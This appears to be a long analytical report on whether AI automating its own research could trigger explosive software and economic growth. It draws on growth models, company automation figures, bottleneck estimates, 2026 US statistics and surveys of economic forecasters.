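*"AI Godfather" Hinton's First RSI Paper* (Dong Jing, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the calculation that drew the most attention to Chan and colleagues' work. If AI takes over all AI research and the returns to research don't fall much, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, fitting a year of today's advances into about five weeks. The equation gives a similar answer. With B = 0.39, progress is ten times as fast once software is about 370 times as efficient, which takes 15 months if efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. This result requires r to stay near its historical value throughout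 the 370-fold improvement.

### The data behind the returns ratio

The previous section showed that technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort when effort grows steadily. Researchers can therefore estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. According to Dong, the estimates Chan and colleagues cite come from three subfields of AI research and have central values between about 1.2 and 1.9.

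Effort is the harder of the two to measure. For language models, *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) first uses the number of papers on natural language processing as a proxy for the number of researchers. This omits researchers in other parts of AI whose ideas language models also use. If the missing effort grew faster than the number of papers, the estimate of r is too high.

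Ho and Whitfill also estimated r with figures from inside an AI lab. Software efficiency grew at a rate of about 1.1 a year and research staff at 0.85, so if staff were the only input, r would be 1.1/0.85, or 1.3. But experiments also need computing power, which grew faster, at 1.3 a year. If computing accounts for two thirds of research effort, total effort grew at about 1.15 and r falls to 0.96. Extra AI researchers would add only to the remaining third, which cuts the effective return to about 0.3. The assumption about computing's role in research can therefore change the result from acceleration to slowdown, and the historical data do not show which assumption is right. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to find out, such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing.

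The value of λ, 1.40, is also odd because Jones sets λ below 1 to account for researchers duplicating one another's work. With λ at 1.40, doubling the effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Long-run growth rates determine only the ratio of λ to β, so the separate values are less reliable than r. If λ were 1 and r still 1.39, the blow-up in the example would come after 23 months instead of 17.

Li and colleagues turned the interval from 0.73 to 2.09 into a full probability distribution. Under that distribution, the chance that r exceeds 1 is 74 percent. If it does, the median time to the blow-up is about 17 months, but there is a 15 percent chance that it takes more than five years and a 7 percent chance that it takes more than ten. The long waits come from values of r only slightly above 1, for which progress accelerates very slowly. Li and colleagues present these numbers as an illustration,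 and the numbers are no more reliable than the interval they are based on.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops the assumption that AI already does all the research. In its model, more capable AI can do a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient AI does more work per unit of computing on the tasks it can already do. With fixed computing power and human staff, growth keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough, and rapid progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other. Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough and that the rate of efficiency progress is right at the threshold. The acceleration occurs in 49 percent of simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the result, more than all other quantities combined, so measuring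 that rate better would reduce the uncertainty most.

### Feedback between software, hardware and output

A fixed stock of chips is a strict assumption. AI could also design better chips, and a growing economy could pay for more of them. Davidson has since studied such combined loops with Halperin, Houlden and Korinek in the 2026 paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* According to Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, they assume that AI can do research as well as people can, and they measure its computational efficiency instead of trying to measure its intelligence. The amount of AI labour is then

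AI labour = computing power × software efficiency

Ord calls the outcome a "labour explosion" because the AI workers become more numerous but not more intelligent. The model is therefore something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

A simple case with two technologies shows why combined loops are more powerful than separate ones. Let software efficiency grow at rate u and computing power per dollar at rate v, while spending on chips stays constant. Research effort in both fields then grows at u + v. If their returns ratios are r₁ and r₂, steady growth requires

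u = r₁ · (u + v)

v = r₂ · (u + v)

Adding the two lines shows that growth is steady only if r₁ + r₂ = 1. If the sum is larger, growth accelerates, even when each ratio is below 1. With a software ratio of 0.73, growth from software alone would fade, but a hardware ratio of 0.27 would be enough to sustain it. The chip data in the previous section suggest a much higher hardware ratio, since density grew five times as fast as research effort.

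Rising output creates another feedback loop, because it pays for more chips and more research. This loop resembles the m + r condition for the whole economy, which also adds the returns to building things to the returns to finding ideas.

However, these conditions determine only whether growth eventually accelerates, not how long each loop takes. In Ord's examples, a loop can take seconds (rewriting the program that runs an AI agent), months (improving the way companies train a model) or decades (inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines). A strong hardware loop could therefore guarantee eventual acceleration but contribute little in the first ten years.

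### Generation times and delays

Ord calls the time needed for one trip round a loop its generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite. AI systems improve in steps, because someone has to build, train and deploy a new version before it can contribute. As with Roodman's model of the whole economy, growth never becomes infinite if the steps have a fixed length.

For infinitely many improvements to fit into a finite time, the steps have to get shorter quickly enough. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets this condition. If AI researchers run on the computers they improve, and first take two years to double the computers' speed, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Steps lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also get shorter, but they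 take forever in total. The size of each improvement hardly matters, provided that the improvements add up without limit.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, had already discussed training time as a possible bottleneck and considered AI systems that shorten the training of their successors. Ord expects generation times to stop shrinking at some minimum. Growth would then have four phases. It would start at the pace of human research, speed up as automation shortened the generation time, settle at a much faster but constant rate, and finally level off as the software approached its limits. Growth accelerates only in the second phase, and an analyst who fitted a hyperbola to that phase would predict far too much later growth.

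Li and colleagues reached a compatible result by adding a delay to the research equation. They assume that companies need D months to deploy an improvement, so today's research effort depends on the software of D months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the latest software. Any fixed delay, however short, keeps A finite at every date. Research effort over the next D months depends entirely on software that already exists, so the gain in that period must be finite. The same reasoning then applies to each later period of D months.

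Growth still accelerates whenever r is greater than 1. In the long run the logarithm of A is multiplied by r in every period of length D, so it doubles every

D × ln 2 / ln r

With D = 3 months and r = 1.39, this is about 6.4 months. At that pace, software would go from a thousand times today's efficiency to a million times in 6.4 months, and to a trillion times in another 6.4 months. Removing the infinity is therefore little reassurance about the next few years. The length of the delay matters more, since a twelve-month delay stretches each of those intervals to about two years. The result also applies only if every improvement is delayed, and Li and colleagues do not extend it to systems in which some improvements help research immediately.

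Companies could slow the loop by moving AI researchers to other work, such as safety. In the model without a delay, moving a constant share of them only postpones the blow-up, however large the share, but moving a share that rises as AI improves can prevent it. With r = 1.39, growth becomes exponential if the share reaches 47 percent when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85 percent when it is a thousand times as capable.

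### What AI companies have reported

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that AI completed 26 percent of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. By September, OpenAI's systems were routinely completing research tasks that would have taken its staff days. OpenAI also counted 3.1 agent-workdays (each a day's worth of running time by an AI agent) for every human workday by mid-August. It reported that the number of experiments had risen and that staff were handing over more complex tasks.

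Automation is moving fast, but the measured pace depends heavily on what a company counts. According to Dong, AI wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent by May 2026. Yet in March 2026, AI was completing only about 1 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision.

None of the figures measures r. Suppose two labs each use identical agents to double their research effort every year. In one, software efficiency rises 2.6-fold a year, so r is about 1.39. In the other, it rises 1.7-fold, so r is about 0.73. Both labs could publish the same share of completed tasks and the same number of agent-workdays, even though after full automation progress would accelerate in the first and fade in the second. Telling them apart would require knowing how much the extra effort improved the software.

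Li and colleagues make the same point about OpenAI's figures and note two complications that the company acknowledges. Its computing power grew over the same period, so the extra experiments cannot all be attributed to agents, and people still directed the work and delayed parts of it. An agent-workday is also not the same as a day of skilled research. Having AI do 26 percent of the work may speed research up only modestly. If AI did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be 1.35 times as fast.

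Counting results instead of hours raises other problems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that one of its models had produced, in 372 groups of related results. It withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. Anyone measuring the rate of new ideas would have to choose whether to count manuscripts or groups, and that choice affects any estimate of r.

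A January 2026 workshop report from CSET, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, found that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release, and called these releases patchy. The companies have published enough to make a strong feedback loop plausible, but not enough for outsiders to calculate its strength.

### From faster AI progress to faster economic growth

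Even a confirmed acceleration in AI research would not prove that world output was about to accelerate, because AI can improve quickly by one measure while its economic value rises slowly. Ord's example is reliability. If a system goes from failing at one task in a hundred to one in a thousand, its average time between failures grows tenfold, but the share of tasks it completes rises only from 99 to 99.9 percent. A perfectly reliable system would have an infinite time between failures and might still be unable to do most jobs.

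Software efficiency has the same limitation. Much of the recent progress in AI comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Ord warns that progress may level off where no such check exists. Even with unlimited computing power, AI might then be brilliant at research on algorithms but poor at many other kinds of work.

How much a fast-growing sector raises total growth also depends on its share of output. If AI companies produced 2 percent of world output and the rest of the economy kept growing by 3 percent, AI output would have to grow by about 1,350 percent in a year to raise total growth to 30 percent. Total growth of 30 percent would have to come from other industries using AI to produce more.

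*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) studies how AI might spread to those industries. In its model, AI uses the data that people create at work to learn their jobs and gradually replace them. Data from one task can also help automate similar ones. Automation may be fast at first in closely related tasks, but it always slows later. With a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks that people do falls towards zero more and more slowly, because for some tasks employing a person remains cheaper than using scarce computing power.

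If the economy can build more capital, growth instead becomes explosive within a finite time, even if tasks depend heavily on one another and each additional piece of data helps less than the last. Data make existing machines more productive and allow them to take on new tasks, and data do not wear out as machines do. Farboodi and colleagues thus derive explosive growth without assuming that AI automates AI research. But they prove only that it happens eventually, which could be after a thirty-year plan ends. Wages also stagnate in the long run in their model, so output could soar without much increase in most people's pay.

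AI's share of Anthropic's research work rose from 1 to 26 percent in a year when the IMF still expected world output to grow by about 3 percent. That forecast is only weak evidence against a later acceleration, because five months is a short time for companies elsewhere to change how they work. Economic growth could also accelerate without an explosion in AI research. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model with constant technology, output still grows by 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs $15,000 and the economy saves a fifth of its output.

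## Looking for bottlenecks that would slow the acceleration

In the previous section's models, growth became explosive when machines could do all, or nearly all, of the work. In a real economy, machines may be unable to do some necessary tasks for a long time. These tasks, which economists call weak links or bottlenecks, could limit total output however fast everything else improves.

Farming has already gone through something similar. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with a single combine harvester. Yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of US output to a couple of percent, because food became cheap and people spent the savings on other things. This example is from economist Benjamin Jones's *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, a review of Davidson's 2021 report. A more recent example is computing, where a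 desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) takes this comparison from an essay by Charles Jones, the growth economist discussed in earlier sections. Despite this increase in computing power, US income per person kept growing by about 2 percent a year.

### What a free task is worth

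Suppose that output Y requires software X and everything else Z, combined by the formula

Y^(−p) = a·X^(−p) + b·Z^(−p), where p = (1 − σ)/σ

The constants a and b are weights. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. When σ is near zero, the two inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra software is useless without more of everything else. When σ is 1 or above, unlimited software would make output unlimited. Weak links are the case in between, where σ is below 1 and p is positive.

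In competitive markets, the share of GDP that people spend on software is

s = a·X^(−p) / Y^(−p)

and the share they spend on everything else is 1 − s = b·Z^(−p) / Y^(−p). Now let software become infinitely abundant. X^(−p) falls to zero, so the new level of output Y′ satisfies

Y′^(−p) = b·Z^(−p) = (1 − s)·Y^(−p)

which gives

Y′/Y = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The gain depends only on the task's share of GDP and on σ. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this result to software, which is about 2 percent of US GDP. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1, and infinite software multiplies output by 1/0.98, a gain of 2 percent. A tenfold increase in software is enough for a gain of 1.8 percent.

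| What becomes infinitely abundant | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Half of all paid labour (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Half of GDP | 1.35 | 2 | 4 |
| 95% of GDP | 3.6 | 20 | 400 |

*Output is a multiple of its starting level.*

The second row is Jones and Tonetti's rough measure of all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by 19 percent at their preferred σ of 0.3. Spread over ten years, that gain would add less than two percentage points to annual growth.

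The software row probably understates what software contributes. The 2 percent is the publishing industry's share, so it leaves out the programs that banks and retailers write for themselves. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) finds that software products and software research accounted for half of US labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024. The formula also holds everything else fixed, so it ignores any inventions that unlimited software might lead to.

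### Benjamin Jones and Davidson

Benjamin Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson used the same formula with an elasticity of two thirds and found that income would quadruple. If half of all tasks means half of GDP, Jones's result requires an elasticity of about 0.37, which explains the whole difference. Spread over five years, Jones's figure means growth of 8 percent a year and Davidson's means 32 percent.

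The available estimates support Jones. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3 on average, and newer papers that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits for σ, because firms can also change which tasks they give to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute. The share of income paid for computers is consistent with these estimates. It fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. If σ were above 1, the share should have risen.

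Jones also doubted that history makes 30 percent growth plausible. The argument that growth could rise tenfold because it did so before, from 0.3 to 3 percent, depends on the starting rate. If ancient growth was 0.03 percent, the increase was a hundredfold. Either way, history only shows that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson conceded the point about the ratio, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3 percent growth.

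Davidson then suggested a route with fewer obstacles. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while average world output per person is about $10,000. If AI raised everyone to the higher level in 18 years, output per person would grow by about 30 percent a year without waiting for exotic inventions. Jones replied that most countries fail to adopt existing technology, mainly because of problems such as corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and that Davidson had not explained how AI would solve them. Davidson answered that a shortage of skilled labour is also to blame, and that AI could supply that labour. But Davidson's claim that this route needs little new infrastructure is hard to accept, because people who spend $1 million a year tend to live in large houses, and many more of these would have to be built.

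By the end, Jones and Davidson were closer on how long 30 percent growth could last. Jones found a decade of it more plausible than a century, and Davidson agreed that the rate becomes less plausible the longer it lasts.

### Jones and Tonetti's account of past growth

Jones and Tonetti measured how much automation has contributed to US growth and used the result to simulate the future. They label the numbers preliminary, and the numbers have changed. The February abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), reported that machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than other sources of productivity. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) attributed around half of past growth to automation. The figures below come from version 0.4, dated 29 March, unless a later source is named.

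In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and a firm automates a task once machines become cheaper. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Total factor productivity (TFP) therefore grows at

baseline growth + capital's share of income × machine advantage

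The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else unrelated to machines. The machine advantage is how much faster machines improve than people.

To separate the two, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people were still doing.

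This automation makes workers look more productive even if their skills never change, because the same number of people concentrate on fewer tasks. The effect equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, or 1.7/0.7 = 2.4 percent a year. Labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year, so the baseline was at most −0.1 percent. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital received 35 percent of income, so the machine advantage was at least 3.6 points. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950.

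The calculation assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. It also depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgements. If the true automation rate were half the estimate, the lower limit on the machine advantage would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the measurement many times, but repetition would not correct an error that ChatGPT makes every time.

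### The simulated futures

The forward-looking model adds the ideas equation from the earlier sections, with λ = 1 and β = 3. A fixed share of output goes to research, which improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and therefore spending on research. People get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year, the population grows by 1 percent a year, and σ is 0.3.

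In one scenario AI continues the past pattern of private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the machine advantage was 9.5 points. The slides for a talk of 1 May, Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), contain newer results:

| Scenario | Year | Growth in March paper | Growth in May slides | Income relative to steady 2% growth (May) |
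|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI continues the past | Start | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| | 2050 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.04 |
| | 2075 | 2.5% | 2.6% | 1.15 |
| | 2100 | 2.9% | 3.0% | 1.38 |
| Everything improves like computers | 2020 | 4.2% | 4.7% | 1.0 |
| | 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% | 1.5 |
| | 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% | 3.2 |
| | 2050 | | | 23.5 |

*Growth is in output per person. Some dates are inferences from the spacing of the points on the graphs and the size of the income gains. The March paper dates a 13 percent income gain to 2060, but its growth rates imply about 2075.*

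Jones and Tonetti ran each scenario with three different assumptions about the last tasks: machines eventually do everything, 3 percent of tasks always need people, or the share that needs people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slow scenario, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. In the fast one, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, in which case growth eventually falls back towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve.

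The fast scenario begins with a break in 2020. With that break, US income per person would now be growing by about 6 percent a year. Growth is not that fast, so the break did not happen. If it came in 2026 instead, growth would reach 13 percent around 2046.

Whether growth explodes depends on a number Φ, which plays the same role here as the returns ratio r in AI research. It is roughly

Φ = (human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / GDP growth

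Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, growth in output per person approaches Φ/(1 − Φ) times population growth. Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 2.06 for the fast scenario and 0.95 for the slow one. Even in the slow scenario, growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year, but so slowly that it is only about 3 percent in 2100.

They attribute the slowness to σ. Putting σ = 0.5 into the formula and keeping the other numbers gives Φ = 1.3, so growth would explode in the slow scenario too. Halving the automation rate gives Φ = 0.57 and long-run growth of 1.3 percent. The forecast of slow acceleration depends on σ being well below 1, which the estimates support, but reasonable inputs can produce either explosive or slow growth in the far future.

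In the essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones writes that machines must take over the vast majority of weak links before growth can accelerate, which delays the large gains. Harm may come sooner, since breaking one link breaks the whole chain. Despite this delay in the gains, Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

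### How fast the remaining tasks could go

Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. This objection is strong because when a task becomes a bottleneck, its price rises, and so does the reward for automating it. The historical automation rate already includes some of this effect, but not the effect of adding millions of AI researchers.

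Coey also points out that the model lumps all ideas together, so it cannot represent AI research speeding itself up, and that AI might change λ and β. Both are fair criticisms of a forecast based on data from before capable AI. Coey's suggestion of adding digital workers, whose numbers can grow quickly, helps less. If they can do only software engineering, the other weak links remain, and if they can do everything, the model already predicts an explosion. Coey concedes that proposing such extensions is much easier than building them, and gives no alternative forecast.

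The blog Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The post predicts robots with the general abilities of a typical worker by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that may need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires.

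By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. Getting that down to 1 percent by 2030 would mean automating about 34 percent of the remaining tasks each year, roughly 20 times the historical rate. Even in computers and software, the rate has been only 3 to 4 percent a year.

The blogger is right that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, could not have revealed such a break. The blogger also argues persuasively that the disagreement is about timing, since both sides expect explosive growth once machines can do everything. The evidence on timing is weaker. AI can complete increasingly long tasks at a computer, and the blogger asserts that this trend will extend to physical work, citing two papers on robot dexterity. The blogger is wrong that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, because σ would then determine how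 severely scarce energy or land held back output.

### Limits outside the labour market

New technology often needs new buildings and ways of working. Rinehart (2026) told the Senate banking committee that US factories did not finish converting to electricity until the 1940s. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the Pentagon's research agency held a race for them in 2005. Davidson counters that AI could give medical, legal or business advice without new infrastructure, and could coach less skilled workers through physical jobs. The Richmond Fed also reports that AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did at the same stage, but using a chatbot is easier than rebuilding a factory to use AI.

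Energy could become the weak link that Bayesian Investor expects after 2030. If energy use rose in step with output at 30 percent a year, the world would need ten times as much energy in under nine years. The formula for a free task suggests the limit is real but fairly distant. Suppose energy accounts for 5 percent of GDP and its supply never grows, while everything else becomes infinitely abundant. With σ = 0.3, output could still rise 3.6-fold, equivalent to growth of 14 percent a year for a decade.

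Some research has to wait for experiments. Benjamin Jones's example is an AI system that needs a larger particle collider to choose between its theories. More intelligence cannot make the collider's concrete set faster, or shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years. Coey suggests that AI could reduce the number of experiments scientists need by choosing better ones. This would help most in fields where researchers now waste many attempts, and least where a single slow test answers the question.

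Laws and interest groups may cause longer delays. Jones expects doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions to resist replacement, and notes that most people live in countries that do not make full use of existing technology. Davidson replies that AI could do most of the work while a licensed person signs it off. If a single region allowed full automation, others would copy it or fall behind. This competition makes a permanent block unlikely, but Davidson accepts that politics could delay growth significantly, which would matter for a ten-year plan.

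Consumers may also prefer some services to be provided by people. Charles Jones gives art, music and sport as examples, and adds that radiologists are more numerous and better paid today than in 2016, when Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. If spending shifts towards services that only people can provide, growth slows to the pace at which those services improve. The counter-argument is that such preferences limit only what human consumers buy, so an economy could still grow by building factories, power stations and more AI. Davidson similarly distinguishes the output that people consume from the output that AI systems and robots use.

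### The statistics so far

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). An earlier estimate for the third quarter was 3.4 percent, and *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) links the upward revision to consumer spending and to investment in AI and software. One strong quarter is poor evidence of a new trend, because the rate has swung between almost zero and more than 4 percent since the beginning of 2025. Growth has averaged 3.1 percent since 1947.

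Productivity is more informative, because automation should raise output per hour. It grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The longer averages are much less dramatic:

| Period | Growth in output per hour per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
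| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth has recovered from a weak decade to roughly its long-run average. In manufacturing, output per hour fell slightly over the past year.

AI also adds to GDP through spending on data centres, whether or not it makes anyone more productive. The Richmond Fed attributes nearly 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025 to AI investment. But investment figures can exaggerate the effect, because companies import much of the equipment and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) makes the same point about the third quarter, when AI investment was very large but its net contribution was more modest.

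Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend on which businesses are surveyed and what counts as use. According to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms. The Richmond Fed cites a Stanford figure of 78 percent for 2024. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, only 37 percent of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

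Someone who expects slow change would predict figures much like these. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) estimates that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. That is about 0.15 percentage points of growth a year, far too little to detect when a single revision can change a quarter's growth by 0.9 points. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, the growth rate rises by about a hundredth of a percentage point each year until 2050.

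The fast view is also consistent with ordinary growth in 2026. To get from 2.5 percent growth today to 30 percent in 2040, the growth rate would have to rise by about a fifth every year, reaching 3 percent in 2027, 3.6 percent in 2028 and 5 percent in 2030. If growth can't accelerate until general-purpose robots arrive, it could stay near 2.5 percent until 2030 and then rise more steeply. So the only claim that is hard to reconcile with the present data is that explosive growth has already begun.

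A clear rise in productivity growth also would not show whether growth will keep accelerating. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, point out that an invention like the light bulb raises growth only while it spreads. Afterward, output per hour stays higher but grows at its old rate. A few years of 4 percent growth could come from such a one-off gain.

Labour's share of income may eventually help distinguish the two futures. In Jones and Tonetti's model, it falls to zero if machines learn to do everything and rises towards 100 percent if some essential tasks always need people. In the third quarter of 2026 the actual share was 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But capital's share had already risen from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, before AI could have had much effect, so the record low is weak evidence that AI is removing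 the last bottlenecks.

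## Checking the extrapolation against forecasters and bond markets

The US statistics for 2026 are consistent with either a slow acceleration in growth or a fast one that has yet to begin, so an analyst testing a growth model needs to look at expectations as well as data. Economists and experienced forecasters have estimated future US growth with and without rapid AI progress. The fixed rates at which investors lend to governments for thirty years also give some evidence of what they expect. If a model predicts 30 percent growth in 2040 and almost everyone else expects 3 percent, the analyst should be able to explain what the others have missed.

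### What five groups expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants about eight hours on average.

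Participants gave their overall forecasts and then forecast again under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of the jobs that would take that person five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days. The scenarios don't specify how many businesses use these abilities.

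On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent and the public 18 percent. The median forecasts for US growth were:

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts (companies and policy) | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
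| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

These forecasts are modest compared with the growth in the previous sections' models, but high compared with official forecasts. Karger and colleagues collected nine other forecasts for 2025–29, and eight of them were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. The two they collected for 2045–49 were 1.3 and 1.6 percent.

Economists' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario are modest partly because they expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6 percent to 55 percent by 2050, which by itself lowers annual growth by about half a percentage point. They expect output per worker to grow by 4 percent a year, twice the present rate. Their written reasons for not expecting faster growth include weak links, an ageing population, shortages of power and chips, and the decades that electricity and cars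 took to raise productivity.

The organisers' summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, also describes the reasoning of the 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030. They tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh everything else. Some doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure in such a world, or that the United States would still exist.

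### The spread and the outliers

The forecasts span a wide range around the medians. For 2045–49 with rapid AI, the typical economist gave a 10 percent chance that growth would be below 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it would be above 7 percent. AI experts put those thresholds at 2.3 and 9.3 percent. When Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' forecasts for that period, the 90th percentile was 8.4 percent.

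The pooled figures don't show how extreme the outliers were, because Karger and colleagues capped growth forecasts at 10 percent to stop a few from dominating the results. Some experts predicted growth well above the cap, but a forecast of 40 percent counts the same as one of 10 percent. The cap is sensible for measuring typical opinion, but it makes the figures poorly suited to studying explosive growth. At least one superforecaster appears to be an outlier. The blogger from the previous section who predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 took part, according to Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026).

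The survey has weaknesses too. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 121 took part. Only two of the economists were from the well-known category, which included Nobel laureates. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have pulled the forecasts towards those rates. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) nevertheless called the results the best estimates available for now, and no other survey asks for growth forecasts in this much detail.

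Earlier surveys also found little expectation of explosive growth. In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (2018), Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus asked experts about growth in world output per person from 2010 to 2100. The median forecast was 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. One decade of growth at 30 percent a year would raise the ninety-year average to about 4.9 percent. If the experts' uncertainty followed a bell curve, they gave an average that high a chance of less than 1 percent.

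The answer options in a survey can affect its results as much as the choice of experts. In a 2023 survey of European economists that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish cite in the paper discussed below, 64 percent said that AI would raise world growth to 4–6 percent over the next decade, and the other 36 percent chose "remain unchanged". Many who chose the higher range commented that they expected a smaller increase.

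### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

People who disagree about future growth might disagree about how capable AI will become, or about what capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham argued in 2025 that the first disagreement was the main one. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 into four parts:

| Source of variation | Share of the total |
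|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

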